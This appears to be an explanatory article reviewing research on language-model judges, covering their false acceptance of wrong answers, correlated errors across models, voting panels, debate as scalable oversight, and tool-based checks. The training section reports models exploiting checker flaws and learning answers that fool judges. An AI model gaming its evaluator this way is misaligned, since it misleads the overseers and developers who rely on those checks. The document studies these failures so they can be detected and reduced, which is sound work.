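Writing a rubric takes more expertise than writing a final answer, because the author has to decide which steps matter and how much credit a nearly correct answer deserves. Two experienced researchers developed each rubric in *ResearcherBench* (2025), a test built on open questions in AI research, because its makers did not trust models to generate the criteria. More recent projects save time by letting models write the first draft, but experts still have to read every item. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted the rubrics for Gonzalez and colleagues, and experts then revised them repeatedly. Claude Opus 5 drafted the task descriptions and rubrics for Lee and colleagues, and the scientists made 112 edits across the 15 problems.

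Like an answer key, a finished rubric can be used to grade any number of answers, but its author can't foresee everything that might go wrong in them. A quarter of the scientists' comments on quality and impact were about things no rubric item covered, even though the same scientists had helped write the rubrics. Lee and colleagues suggest turning such comments into new rubric items, so experts would have to keep reading answers as models improve and make different mistakes.

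When nobody knows the solution, an expert can't list the steps that lead to it. The scientists in that study instead listed necessary conditions, such as which quantities a paper had to measure and which comparisons it had to make. A paper that meets all these conditions can still be wrong, as can an answer that passes checks of units or conservation laws.

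## Why do judges accept wrong answers that look right?

Most judges lean towards accepting answers, and an internally consistent wrong answer gives them little reason to reject it. A judge may follow the candidate's steps without testing the assumption behind them, fill in a missing step, or make the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer. Some judges make the opposite error and reject correct answers. Training a model against a lenient judge makes false acceptance worse, because it rewards the model for wrong answers that the judge accepts.

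### A default towards agreement

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge model-written feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. People labelled the feedback from six of the models that wrote it. Like an open-ended science question, this programming task has many possible right answers. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments, but they typically also accepted more than 75% of the invalid ones, which made incorrect suggestions or described code that wasn't there.

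Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so accuracy was again a poor guide to how well a judge rejected invalid comments. A judge that accepted 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones would be right about 91% of all comments. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 46.5% of invalid comments, but it also accepted the smallest share of valid ones, 83.8%, so it would be right about only 82% of all comments.

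These results don't show why judges lean this way, but part of the reason may be how a judge interprets its task. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models as judges and gave them the answer key. When a prompt told Llama 3.1 8B to give partial credit and forgive minor errors, its accuracy fell from 87% to 77% because it began accepting wrong answers with plausible reasoning. It was apparently judging whether the attempt was reasonable, which is an easier standard to meet than correctness. The same prompt changed Qwen3-14B's accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points.

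Telling a judge to challenge the answer doesn't always help. Sedoc and colleagues had the judge question the answering model before deciding, but when Gemini Flash-Lite was the judge, it accepted any reply that sounded confident.

### A derivation with a false assumption

Suppose an ideal monatomic gas at 300 K fills one half of a rigid, insulated container, and the other half is empty. Someone removes the partition, and the question asks for the final temperature. A model answers 189 K and gives this derivation:

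1. The container is insulated, so no heat enters or leaves, and the expansion is adiabatic.
2. In an adiabatic expansion of an ideal gas, TV^(γ − 1) stays constant.
3. For a monatomic gas, γ = 5/3. The volume doubles, so the temperature falls by a factor of 2^(2/3), from 300 K to 189 K.

The first step and the arithmetic in the third are right. The second step uses a real formula, but it holds only for a reversible expansion, one slow enough for the gas to stay close to equilibrium. A gas rushing into a vacuum is far from equilibrium, so the formula doesn't apply.

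A judge that follows the steps will probably accept this answer. Each line seems to lead to the next, and the units are right. The formula also gives the correct 300 K in the limiting case where the volume doesn't change. The result fits the familiar fact that gases often cool when they expand.

An answer of 189 K violates conservation of energy. No heat enters or leaves the gas, and the gas does no work because it has nothing to push against, so its internal energy can't change. The internal energy of an ideal gas depends only on its temperature, so the gas stays at 300 K. To cool to 189 K, each mole would have to lose about 1,400 joules.

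The check takes less work than the derivation, but the judge has to start from the question instead of the candidate answer. Zhou and colleagues drew a similar distinction between cases where the judge worked out at least part of its own solution and cases where it only inspected the candidate's. A judge that only inspects can find a contradiction or an obvious gap, but it is less likely to notice a valid formula used where it doesn't apply.

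Laddha and colleagues found signs that plausible reasoning can mislead judges. Qwen2.5-3B judged answers to GSM-Plus, a set of school-level word problems, with 96.0% accuracy when it had to reply in one word, but with 85.5% accuracy when it could reason at length first. The new errors were mostly on answers with partly correct reasoning and a wrong result. The plausible steps misled the judge even though it had the answer key and only needed to compare each answer's result with it.

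More reasoning may not be the only cause, because the one-word prompt also told the judge to look only at the final answer. Reasoning can also help. It raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71% to 95% on a test of what pronouns refer to, where the judge has to work through the sentence to see which answer fits.

### Supplying the missing step

A derivation can also leave out something it needs, and a judge may supply it without noticing. In *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 900 logic problems in ordinary language, with solution steps that a theorem-proving program, Prover9, can check. One problem included a rule that "operational" and "dispensers" together imply "controlled". QwQ-32B drew that conclusion without citing the rule. Prover9 rejected the step, but the language model judges accepted it.

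The omission did little harm here, because the missing rule was part of the problem and the conclusion was true. Many human readers would have let it pass. In the gas derivation, filling in what the answer omits leads to a wrong verdict. The formula requires a reversible expansion, which the answer never establishes, and a judge that assumes this condition is met adds a false premise.

Wu and colleagues also compared judges with human labels on whole proofs. All the judges had reference solutions, but DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with the labels on 71% of proofs, and its reasoning version and Gemini 3 Pro each agreed on 84%. Agreement rose to 95% when DeepSeek-V3.2 only translated the steps into formal logic and Prover9 checked them. The labellers were graduate students who co-wrote the paper, so they may have applied the same strict standard as Prover9. The disagreements also include correct proofs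 that the judges rejected.

*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compares an eight-billion-parameter judge with a strict symbolic checker on 400 responses to mathematics problems. The two disagreed on 59, and every time the judge had accepted a response that the checker had not. The judge gave credit for unfinished work, which favours models that write long partial solutions. Some of the 59 may have been correct, though, because the checker erred by rejecting correct responses.

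### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can lead a judge to abandon a correct verdict, even though it should help the judge find mistakes. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), three small models judged answers with and without the accompanying explanations. Of the wrong answers that the judges rejected without an explanation on MMLU-Pro, they accepted 61% after reading DeepSeek-V3's explanations, but only 8% after reading those from OLMo2-7B, a much weaker model.

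DeepSeek-V3's explanations also corrected few of the judges' earlier mistakes. Judges that had first accepted a wrong answer rejected it in 18% of cases after reading DeepSeek-V3's explanation, compared with 58% after reading OLMo2-7B's.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the judges could reason briefly before judging an answer without its explanation, but had to give an immediate verdict when they saw the explanation. In a smaller test on 40 mathematics questions, the judges could reason both times, and the explanations raised their accuracy from 85% to 91%. Nineteen undergraduates who judged the same questions scored 84% without explanations and 81% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations may therefore do the most harm when a judge reads them without reasoning further.

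Judges seem to accept wrong answers mainly because they lack the facts to see that a claim is false, rather than because the writing is polished. When Zhu and colleagues rewrote explanations in a more professional style, the judges' balanced score, an average over correct and wrong answers, moved by at most four points in either direction. Adding notes from a stronger model's fact check raised the score by 4.5 to 8.6 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

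Invented citations are hard to catch for the same reason. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that fake references sway both language model and human judges. It is unclear how often this happens with current judges of science answers. A judge that can't search the literature can only compare a citation with what it learned in training, so a real paper published later will be as unfamiliar as an invented one.

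Access to sources helps only if the sources are sound. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) built a system that accepted a disputed factual claim if a trusted source stated the same thing. At first, the system accepted no false claims this way. When they planted matching sources for 30% of the false claims, it did worse than a judge on its own.

Text with no relevant content at all can also fool a judge.

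### Shared misconceptions

Even a judge that solves the problem itself will accept a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake. For example, a judge that applies the mistaken rule that all expanding gases cool may well calculate 189 K too, and accept that answer because it matches.

*Grading the Graders* (2026), which classifies ways of checking a model's reasoning, counts a check as independent only if its errors are not correlated with those of the model being checked. By this standard, a second model's answer is external but not independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence from more than 350 models that the larger and more accurate ones make highly correlated errors, even when different companies built them. Asking the same model again doesn't provide an independent check either. Sedoc and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually chose the same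 option twice, including on many questions it got wrong.

Sedoc and colleagues' results on GPQA may show the effect of shared misconceptions in physics. In chemistry, the answers that GPT-5.4-mini accepted were much more accurate than those it didn't, but in physics the difference was only 9.9 points. They suggest that many of the chemistry errors were faults of reasoning, which a judge can spot without much specialist knowledge, while a judge has to know enough physics to question a plausible intuition. They didn't test this explanation, and the gap in physics could also be small because most of the answers that the judge didn't accept were correct.

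*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using models for research in economic theory, describes the same danger in longer arguments. If the model that proposes a proof and the model that attacks it both accept a false lemma, the proof survives every attack, so a judge's failure to refute an argument doesn't show that the argument is correct.

### Which error is more common?

Among the three best small judges that Laddha and colleagues tested, 60% to 65% of errors were false acceptances. This is a share of the judges' errors, whereas a false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts. Suppose that 10% of a judge's verdicts are wrong, that 62.5% of those errors are false acceptances, and that 75% of the candidate answers are correct. The judge would then accept 25% of wrong answers and reject 5% of correct ones, a fivefold difference, even though its false acceptances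 would outnumber its false rejections by less than two to one.

Some of these false acceptances may not be the judges' errors. A program produced the labels, and it marked an answer wrong whenever it couldn't extract a final choice. On the school-level science questions, all three judges scored within half a point of 88%. Such similar scores could mean the judges shared most of their mistakes, but they could also result from the program mislabelling about 12% of the answers.

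*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in the automatic checks that developers use for training. The last four rows of the table come from this review, and the first two come from Jain and colleagues.

| Judge and task | Wrong answers accepted (f) | Correct answers rejected (1 − a) |
|---|---|---|
| Most of 14 judges, Python feedback | typically over 75% | under 4% |
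| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Python feedback | 46.5% | 16.2% |
| Language model judge, competition mathematics | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Weak judge, science rubrics | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Weak judge, medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% |

The figures for rubrics treat the verdicts of a panel of leading models as correct, so they miss any error that the panel shared with the judge. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, is the clear exception to the pattern. But researchers made the wrong answers it judged by corrupting correct ones, and these may have been easier to reject than a model's natural mistakes.

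Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends on what it checks and who built it. Programs that compare an answer with a key by fixed rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In the studies they reviewed, almost all the mathematics answers that such programs accepted were correct, but the programs recognised only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. Replacing such a program with a language model fixes many wrongful rejections but also leads to more false acceptances.

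### Judges that are too strict

Language model judges also reject correct answers, particularly ones in an unusual form. In the LogicGraph problem with the uncited rule, one of two conditions also had to hold, and each ruled out infection. Another model's solution concluded in a single step that there was no infection. DeepSeek-V3.2, judging alone, called the step invalid, but Prover9 confirmed it. Laddha and colleagues found that their best judges sometimes rejected correct answers to competition problems because of uncommon notation or a non-standard derivation. *Theorist Toolbox* reports false alarms when the judge used a different convention from the author or demanded a more general result than the argument needed.

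Asking a judge to be strict can make it less accurate. When Laddha and colleagues told Phi-4-mini to be strict and let it reason at length, its accuracy fell from 88% to 76% because its reasoning led it to reject correct answers.

Gupta and Joshi report that, in Zhou and colleagues' work, a judge without a key rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A default towards agreement therefore can't fully explain judges' errors.

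New research results may also contradict what the judge learned in training. Metales and Grabenheinrich found that language model judges were cautious about claims without a source and rejected true ones. The judges even rejected sourced updates that contradicted their prior beliefs. The study tested simple factual claims, but a judge that treats its beliefs as settled could also reject a correct scientific finding because it is new.

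### Training against a judge

Developers often train a model by having it answer each question several times and rewarding the answers that a judge accepts. When the judge accepts a wrong answer, it inflates the model's score and also makes the model more likely to write similar answers.

In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used training method, each answer gets a reward of 1 or 0. The training signal for an answer is its reward minus the average for the group, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model answers a hard question eight times and is wrong every time. A perfect judge gives every answer 0, so the model learns nothing from the question. If the judge accepts one of the eight, that answer gets a signal of about +2.6 and the others get about −0.4 each, so the model learns to prefer the wrong answer that the judge accepted.

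Random errors usually do less damage. Correct answers earn an average reward of a, and wrong ones earn f, so training favours correct answers as long as a is larger than f. With a = 80% and f = 30%, the difference in reward is half what it would be with a perfect judge. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a set of competition problems, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. Other models are less robust, and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

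But the mechanisms above don't produce random errors. Suppose the same judge accepts 10% of obviously wrong answers and 70% of plausible ones, and a third of the wrong answers are plausible. Its overall f is 30%. Training discourages the obvious mistakes and rewards many of the plausible ones, so plausible ones make up a growing share of the wrong answers that remain. Once they make up 90%, f has risen to 64%, although the judge hasn't changed. The gap between a and f has shrunk from 50 points to 16. A false acceptance rate measured before training would therefore be far too low by the end.

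Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding a flaw to the checker for some arithmetic tasks that let the model reliably trigger false acceptances. The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

The effect also appears with ordinary judges. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions, with a judge applying a rubric to each answer. During training, the model gained credit for rubric items it had previously missed. Under a weak judge, the undeserved share of this new credit rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend under a strong judge. Even so, judges who compared the answers without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78% of prompts. Even a judge good enough to stop a model from earning undeserved credit can't make up for what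 the rubric leaves out.

Training on preferences between answers may have a similar but milder effect. Zhu and colleagues followed Tulu 3.1 8B through its training and looked at wrong answers to school-level mathematics problems that judges had accepted when shown no explanation. Seeing the explanations led judges to reject 72% of these answers before preference training, but only 60% afterwards. The researchers suggest that the training made wrong answers more convincing. The drop did not appear on MMLU, so the effect may not be general.

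Most of the evidence is about mathematics, and 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used models from Alibaba's Qwen family. This evidence gives good reason to expect the same problem in science but doesn't show how large it would be. Having the judge reason before giving its verdict may not prevent the problem. In experiments by Liu and colleagues on tasks with no checkable answer, models trained against such judges learned to write answers that also fooled the separate judge the researchers used as their standard.

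## Do more judges, debate or tools reduce false acceptance?

Extra judges reduce false acceptance much less than they would if their errors were independent, because models tend to be wrong about the same answers. On graduate-level questions, weak judges that read a debate between two stronger models did no better than chance. A single critic has worked better, but the evidence comes from programming problems and puzzles. Tools can catch an error that every judge misses, but only in the parts of an answer that the tools can test.

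### Three judges instead of one

Suppose again that 10% of candidate answers are correct and that the invented judge accepts a = 80% of correct answers and f = 30% of wrong ones. A developer adds two more judges with the same rates and accepts an answer only if all three do. If the judges err independently, the panel accepts 0.8³ = 51% of correct answers and 0.3³ = 2.7% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts about 51 correct ones and 24 wrong ones, so precision rises from 23% to 68%. However, the panel also rejects nearly half of the correct answers.

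A majority vote helps much less. Accepting an answer when at least two of the three judges accept it would let through 90% of correct answers but also 22% of wrong ones, for a precision of 32%. If the three judges always give the same verdict, both rates are the same as for a single judge.

Real panels fall in between. Suppose a third of the wrong answers are plausible, and each judge accepts 70% of those but only 10% of the others. Each judge's f is still 30%. Even if their verdicts are otherwise independent, all three accept 34% of the plausible answers, so the panel's f is 11.5% instead of 2.7%, and its precision is only 33%. In this example, the correlation between two judges' verdicts on wrong answers is 0.38, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical verdicts. Several studies have measured correlations of about that size or higher.

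### How alike are models' mistakes?

The simplest way to compare two models is to mark each of their answers right or wrong and correlate the two lists. But this counts two models as making the same mistake even when they choose different wrong options. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, instead looked at how often two models choose the same option, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. They call their measure CAPA:

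CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the incorrect options. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. Both would be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on 1.3%, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is 14.7/34.7, or about 0.42. The full version uses the probabilities that the models assign to every option, not just their final choices.

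Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on MMLU-Pro and a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend, and finds that models that share a developer or a base architecture also make more similar errors.

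Part of the trend could come from the tests. Strong models fail mainly on hard questions, where one wrong option may be especially tempting, although Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly with difficulty. Wrong answer keys could also contribute, because two models that both give the right answer are then counted as sharing a mistake, and strong models will give the right answer more often.

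Four studies measured correlations directly. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of unknown quantities. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, compared larger models on seven tests, mostly in mathematics but including GPQA. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight models judged which of two responses was better.

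| Study | Same model asked again | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| *Shared Item-Level Error*, Fermi estimates | 0.73–0.91 | 0.37–0.60 |
| Liu, mostly mathematics | 0.68 | 0.52 within a family, 0.47 across families |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | – | 0.33–0.39 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, preferences | – | 0.13–0.28 |

Asking the same model again is clearly the worst way to get a second opinion. Switching to another developer's model helps, but not much more than switching to another model from the same developer. In the study of Fermi estimates, models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answer keys made little difference to the shared errors in that study, but faulty keys could matter more in HLE, where a larger share are disputed.

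There is less evidence from science questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models answered 46 GPQA questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option more often than expected by chance, and they did so confidently. The effect was clear for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, but it could have been luck for Opus 4.7, because Opus and GPT-4.1 were both wrong on only 12 questions. On six questions all four models were wrong, so no vote among them could have found the right answer.

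The choice of models can still matter a lot. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to GPQA Diamond questions, counting only pairs of attempts in which at least one model was wrong. The share ranged from 2% to 47% across four example pairs of models. It also falls when one model is rarely wrong, so a low share doesn't always mean that the two models work differently.

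### What panels achieve in practice

Kohli converts the correlation between judges' errors into a number of "effective votes". If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they carry as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. Nine judges with φ = 0.39 provide about 2.2 effective votes, and adding similar judges could not raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* provided 3.5 effective votes.

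Kohli's panel was barely more accurate than its best member on one set of sentence pairs (72.0% against 71.8%) and less accurate on another (77.7% against 84.2%). When all nine judges agreed on the first set, they were right 91% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would almost never have been wrong. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an independent one. These results may understate the judges' accuracy, because the labels came from a majority vote of 100 people who often disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

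Multiple-choice questions about law gave a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. But a developer without labels may not know which model is best, and a vote at least avoids relying on the worst one.

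Both studies used majority votes, but a developer who wants to avoid false acceptances would normally require unanimity. Nie and colleagues tested unanimity on their 500 HLE answers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three OpenAI models all had to accept an answer, the panel accepted 21 of the 65 correct answers (a = 32%) and 63 of the 435 wrong ones (f = 14%). o3 did slightly better on its own when it reconsidered its verdict five times and had to accept the answer every time. It accepted 28 correct answers and 70 wrong ones. Adding the four other models was therefore no better than having o3 recheck its own work, perhaps because two of them were also from OpenAI and Claude accepted most wrong answers.

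A second judge helped more when it was also strict. With o3 alone, the pipeline of checks accepted about 49 wrong answers and 22 correct ones. Requiring Gemini 2.5 Pro to accept them too, using the same pipeline, cut these to 24 and 16. Gemini removed about half of the false acceptances, but also about a quarter of the correct ones. If the two judges' errors were independent, Gemini would have removed far more of the false acceptances.

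### Favouring similar models

Correlated errors also make a judge unfair. Nie and colleagues compared each judge's score for each answering model with that model's true score. Gemini strongly favoured itself. OpenAI's models overrated each other's answers, though o3 did so less than o3-mini. Claude overrated every model, including itself.

With o3 as the judge, the pipeline removed most of this bias, including the advantage for other OpenAI models. Part of the improvement comes from strictness, because a judge that accepts few answers can't overrate any model by much. The pipeline accepted about 14% of all answers, and 13% of all answers were correct, so its average score was bound to look accurate. Yet more than two thirds of the answers it accepted were wrong. The pipeline can therefore give a model a fair overall score and still be unreliable on that model's individual answers.

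Goel and colleagues' results suggest that choosing a judge from another company, as developers often do, is not enough to avoid self-preference. Nine judges, working without an answer key, assessed 39 models' answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions. Each judge tended to give higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like its own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but each judge still showed a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

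The bias could be large enough to reverse a ranking. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct, but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B had scored 51%.

This can happen even if a judge doesn't recognise its own writing. If it shares misconceptions with the models it judges, its false acceptance rate will be higher for the models that resemble it most. Hiding the author's name or rewriting the answers in a neutral style would not help.

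### Debate on graduate-level questions

In a debate, two models defend opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models with more knowledge than their own. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one. In the gas problem, one debater would defend 189 K and the other 300 K. The second could point out that the gas does no work because it has nothing to push against, which the judge might not have thought of but can check.

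Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. Consultancy can easily mislead judges. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in several studies did better with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. But many of debate's early successes came from tests in which the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. Debate helped in those tests by giving the judge evidence from the passage, and its advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too.

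A judge of science answers can usually see the question but lacks the knowledge to assess the answer. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using multiple-choice questions from GPQA, HLE and SuperGPQA, a larger test covering 285 graduate-level disciplines. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, and kept 620 cases in which exactly one model in a pair was right. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B.

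The researchers compared debate with two other procedures. In double consultancy, the judge reads both models' arguments, but the models don't see each other's. In disagreement resolution, the two models look for the point their disagreement depends on, and either may adopt the other's answer. The table averages the four combinations of judge and model pair.

| Judge's accuracy | GPQA | SuperGPQA | HLE |
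|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 24% | 17% | 17% |
| Debate | 57% | 52% | 38% |
| Double consultancy | 56% | 59% | 55% |
| Disagreement resolution | 71% | 66% | 49% |
| Always choosing the stronger model's answer | 63% | 69% | 62% |

Debate averaged 49.2% over all the tests, while choosing at random between the two models' answers would score 50%. On HLE, judges did worse with debate than they would have by chance. Letting the models respond to each other was no better than having them argue separately on GPQA, and worse on the other tests. The judges apparently could not tell whether a persuasive rebuttal was also correct.

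Disagreement resolution did best overall, with 62.1%, but the judge contributed almost nothing. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607, including the cases where the model with the right answer had given it up. On HLE, the GPT-4o and Claude pair ended with the wrong answer more often than the right one. Disagreement resolution is therefore a way to get a better answer from two models, but it does not filter out wrong ones. Always trusting the stronger model would have scored slightly higher on average (64.6%), but a user would need labels to know which model that was.

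The choice of questions also makes all these methods look better than they would in practice. When both models give the same wrong answer, there is nothing to debate, and the researchers left those cases out. Correlated errors do the most damage in those cases.

When the judge was GPT-4, a stronger model, disagreement resolution lost its advantage and debate did slightly better. A judge probably needs considerable prior knowledge to benefit from an argument between experts.

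### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found clearer gains with a different form of debate. One model proposes an answer and argues for it, then a critic agrees or disagrees and gives reasons. Neither has to argue against its own assessment. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, so none involved science.

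The baseline was consultancy, which used the same proposer but no critic. The researchers measured accuracy with macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and wrong answers and averages the two. They also read the judges' explanations to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
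|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 to 14.0 points, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | None | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | None | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, debate lowered the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the share of wrongly rejected answers about the same. The same reduction would lower the invented judge's false acceptance rate from 30% to between 20% and 23%, and raise its precision from 23% to about 30%. That is useful, but most accepted answers would still be wrong.

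Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge treats the critic's objections as claims to check. In the two failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges also tended to summarise what the debaters said, and gpt-oss-20B largely stopped checking answers once it had a critic to read. With only five pairings, it is hard to separate the effect of these conditions from that of the models' general strength.

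Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds rarely changed a verdict, so a developer could ask for just one critique. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's own, so a developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdict directly. The weak judge is worth keeping mainly if the critic might be dishonest, and these experiments didn't test that.

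The same method may work less well in science. A critic of a program can name an input that makes it fail, and a critic of a puzzle solution can point to a square that breaks the rule. The judge can confirm either without being an expert, and the same is true of the objection about work in the gas problem. But if a critique of the oculomotor palsy answer states that the nerve's nucleus lies in the midbrain, a judge who doesn't know the anatomy can't check it.

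Debate among copies of one model can also help, even though the copies make similar errors. Bi and colleagues gave copies of the same small model different reasoning styles and let them discuss an answer before voting. On three categories of competition mathematics, the share of wrong answers that Qwen3-14B rejected rose from 34–51% to 59–87%. Letting Qwen3-14B reason at length had not produced such a gain. The copies had the same knowledge as the single judge, so the discussion must have helped them use it better. With Gemma 3 12B, however, the share fell in two of the three categories, from 57% to 41% in number theory and from 58% to 44% in counting and probability.

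### Solving the question again

A judge that reads a candidate's reasoning may make the same mistake. One way to prevent this is to have other models answer the question without seeing the candidate's solution, and then compare the results. Zhou and colleagues told judges to solve the problem first, but this didn't help, perhaps because the judges could see the candidate's solution while they worked.

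Liu tested the blind version by having Qwen3-235B write 12 candidate answers to each question and having each method choose one. On GPQA, choosing the answer that four different models most often reached on their own was right 35.9% of the time. Having a single model score the candidates was right 26.3% of the time, and specially trained reward models were right between 26.8% and 32.3% of the time. Choosing the most common answer among the 12 candidates was right 33.3% of the time, so the four models' advantage over that method was only 2.6 points and could be due to chance. The advantage was 6.6 points when DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the candidates.

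The ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than their scores, which are strangely low for a panel that included Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Sedoc and colleagues' tests, that model answered more than three quarters of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly. Something in the setup, perhaps a limit on answer length or a fault in reading the answers, seems to have lowered the scores.

Requiring all four models to agree made the result more reliable. A unanimous answer was always right on two sets of competition mathematics problems, but only 76.9% of the time on GPQA. Liu's figures imply that the models agreed on 26 of the 198 GPQA questions and were wrong on six of those. With so few cases, the true accuracy of a unanimous answer on GPQA could be anywhere from about 58% to 89%.

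The shared mistakes came from habits the models had all learned. In one case they gave a thermochemical quantity in the usual textbook unit, and in another they linked an absorption line to the substance that astronomers most often detect with it. A fifth model with the same habits would have made the same mistakes.

The models were unanimously wrong even more often on MMLU-Pro, on 14.3% of questions. Liu attributes this to the ten answer options making wrong answers more likely to match, but more options should make chance matches rarer. Shared misconceptions, wrong answer keys or a grading fault are more likely causes.

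### Search, code and proof checkers

A panel of models draws on what its members learned in training, and they learned many of the same things. A tool can supply outside evidence, but how much that evidence helps depends on which part of the answer is wrong.

**Literature search** suits answers that rest on a fact or a source. It could settle where the oculomotor nucleus lies, for example. Nie and colleagues' judges had no literature search. Human reviewers found that citing nonexistent works was a common fault in the answers to unsolved questions that the strict o3 pipeline had accepted. Looking up each reference would have exposed many of the fake ones, although a real paper may still not support the claim it is cited for.

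Search can also make judges' errors more alike. Several judges who search separately may all find the same doubtful page, such as the slide behind HLE's disputed answer about a punctured ampoule, and count it as independent confirmation. A judge should therefore compare sources, not just count how many other judges agree.

Zhu and colleagues' small judges improved by several points when they had notes from a fact check. This gives only a rough idea of how much search could help, because another model wrote the notes and could have made mistakes.

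**Running code** can test arithmetic, substitute a solution into an equation or simulate a system. Huang and colleagues used a judge that ran code to test formulas against known conditions, and it agreed closely with experts. They didn't report how well it did without code, so it's unclear how much the code helped. Liu instead ran programs from several models on the same inputs. When all the programs gave identical outputs, they passed a separate set of tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when the outputs differed.

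Whether a program exposes an error depends on what the judge uses it to calculate. In the gas problem, a program that evaluates the candidate's formula will return 189 K and seem to confirm the answer. A program that simulates particles spreading through an insulated box will show that their average energy, and so the temperature, stays the same. To catch the error, the judge has to decide to test the assumption behind the formula rather than the arithmetic, and judges tend to miss that step.

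**A proof checker** such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated premises. Nie and colleagues mention proof checkers as a more powerful check for suitable fields. Wu and colleagues got a large gain by having Prover9 check each step, but every premise was given in their logic problems.

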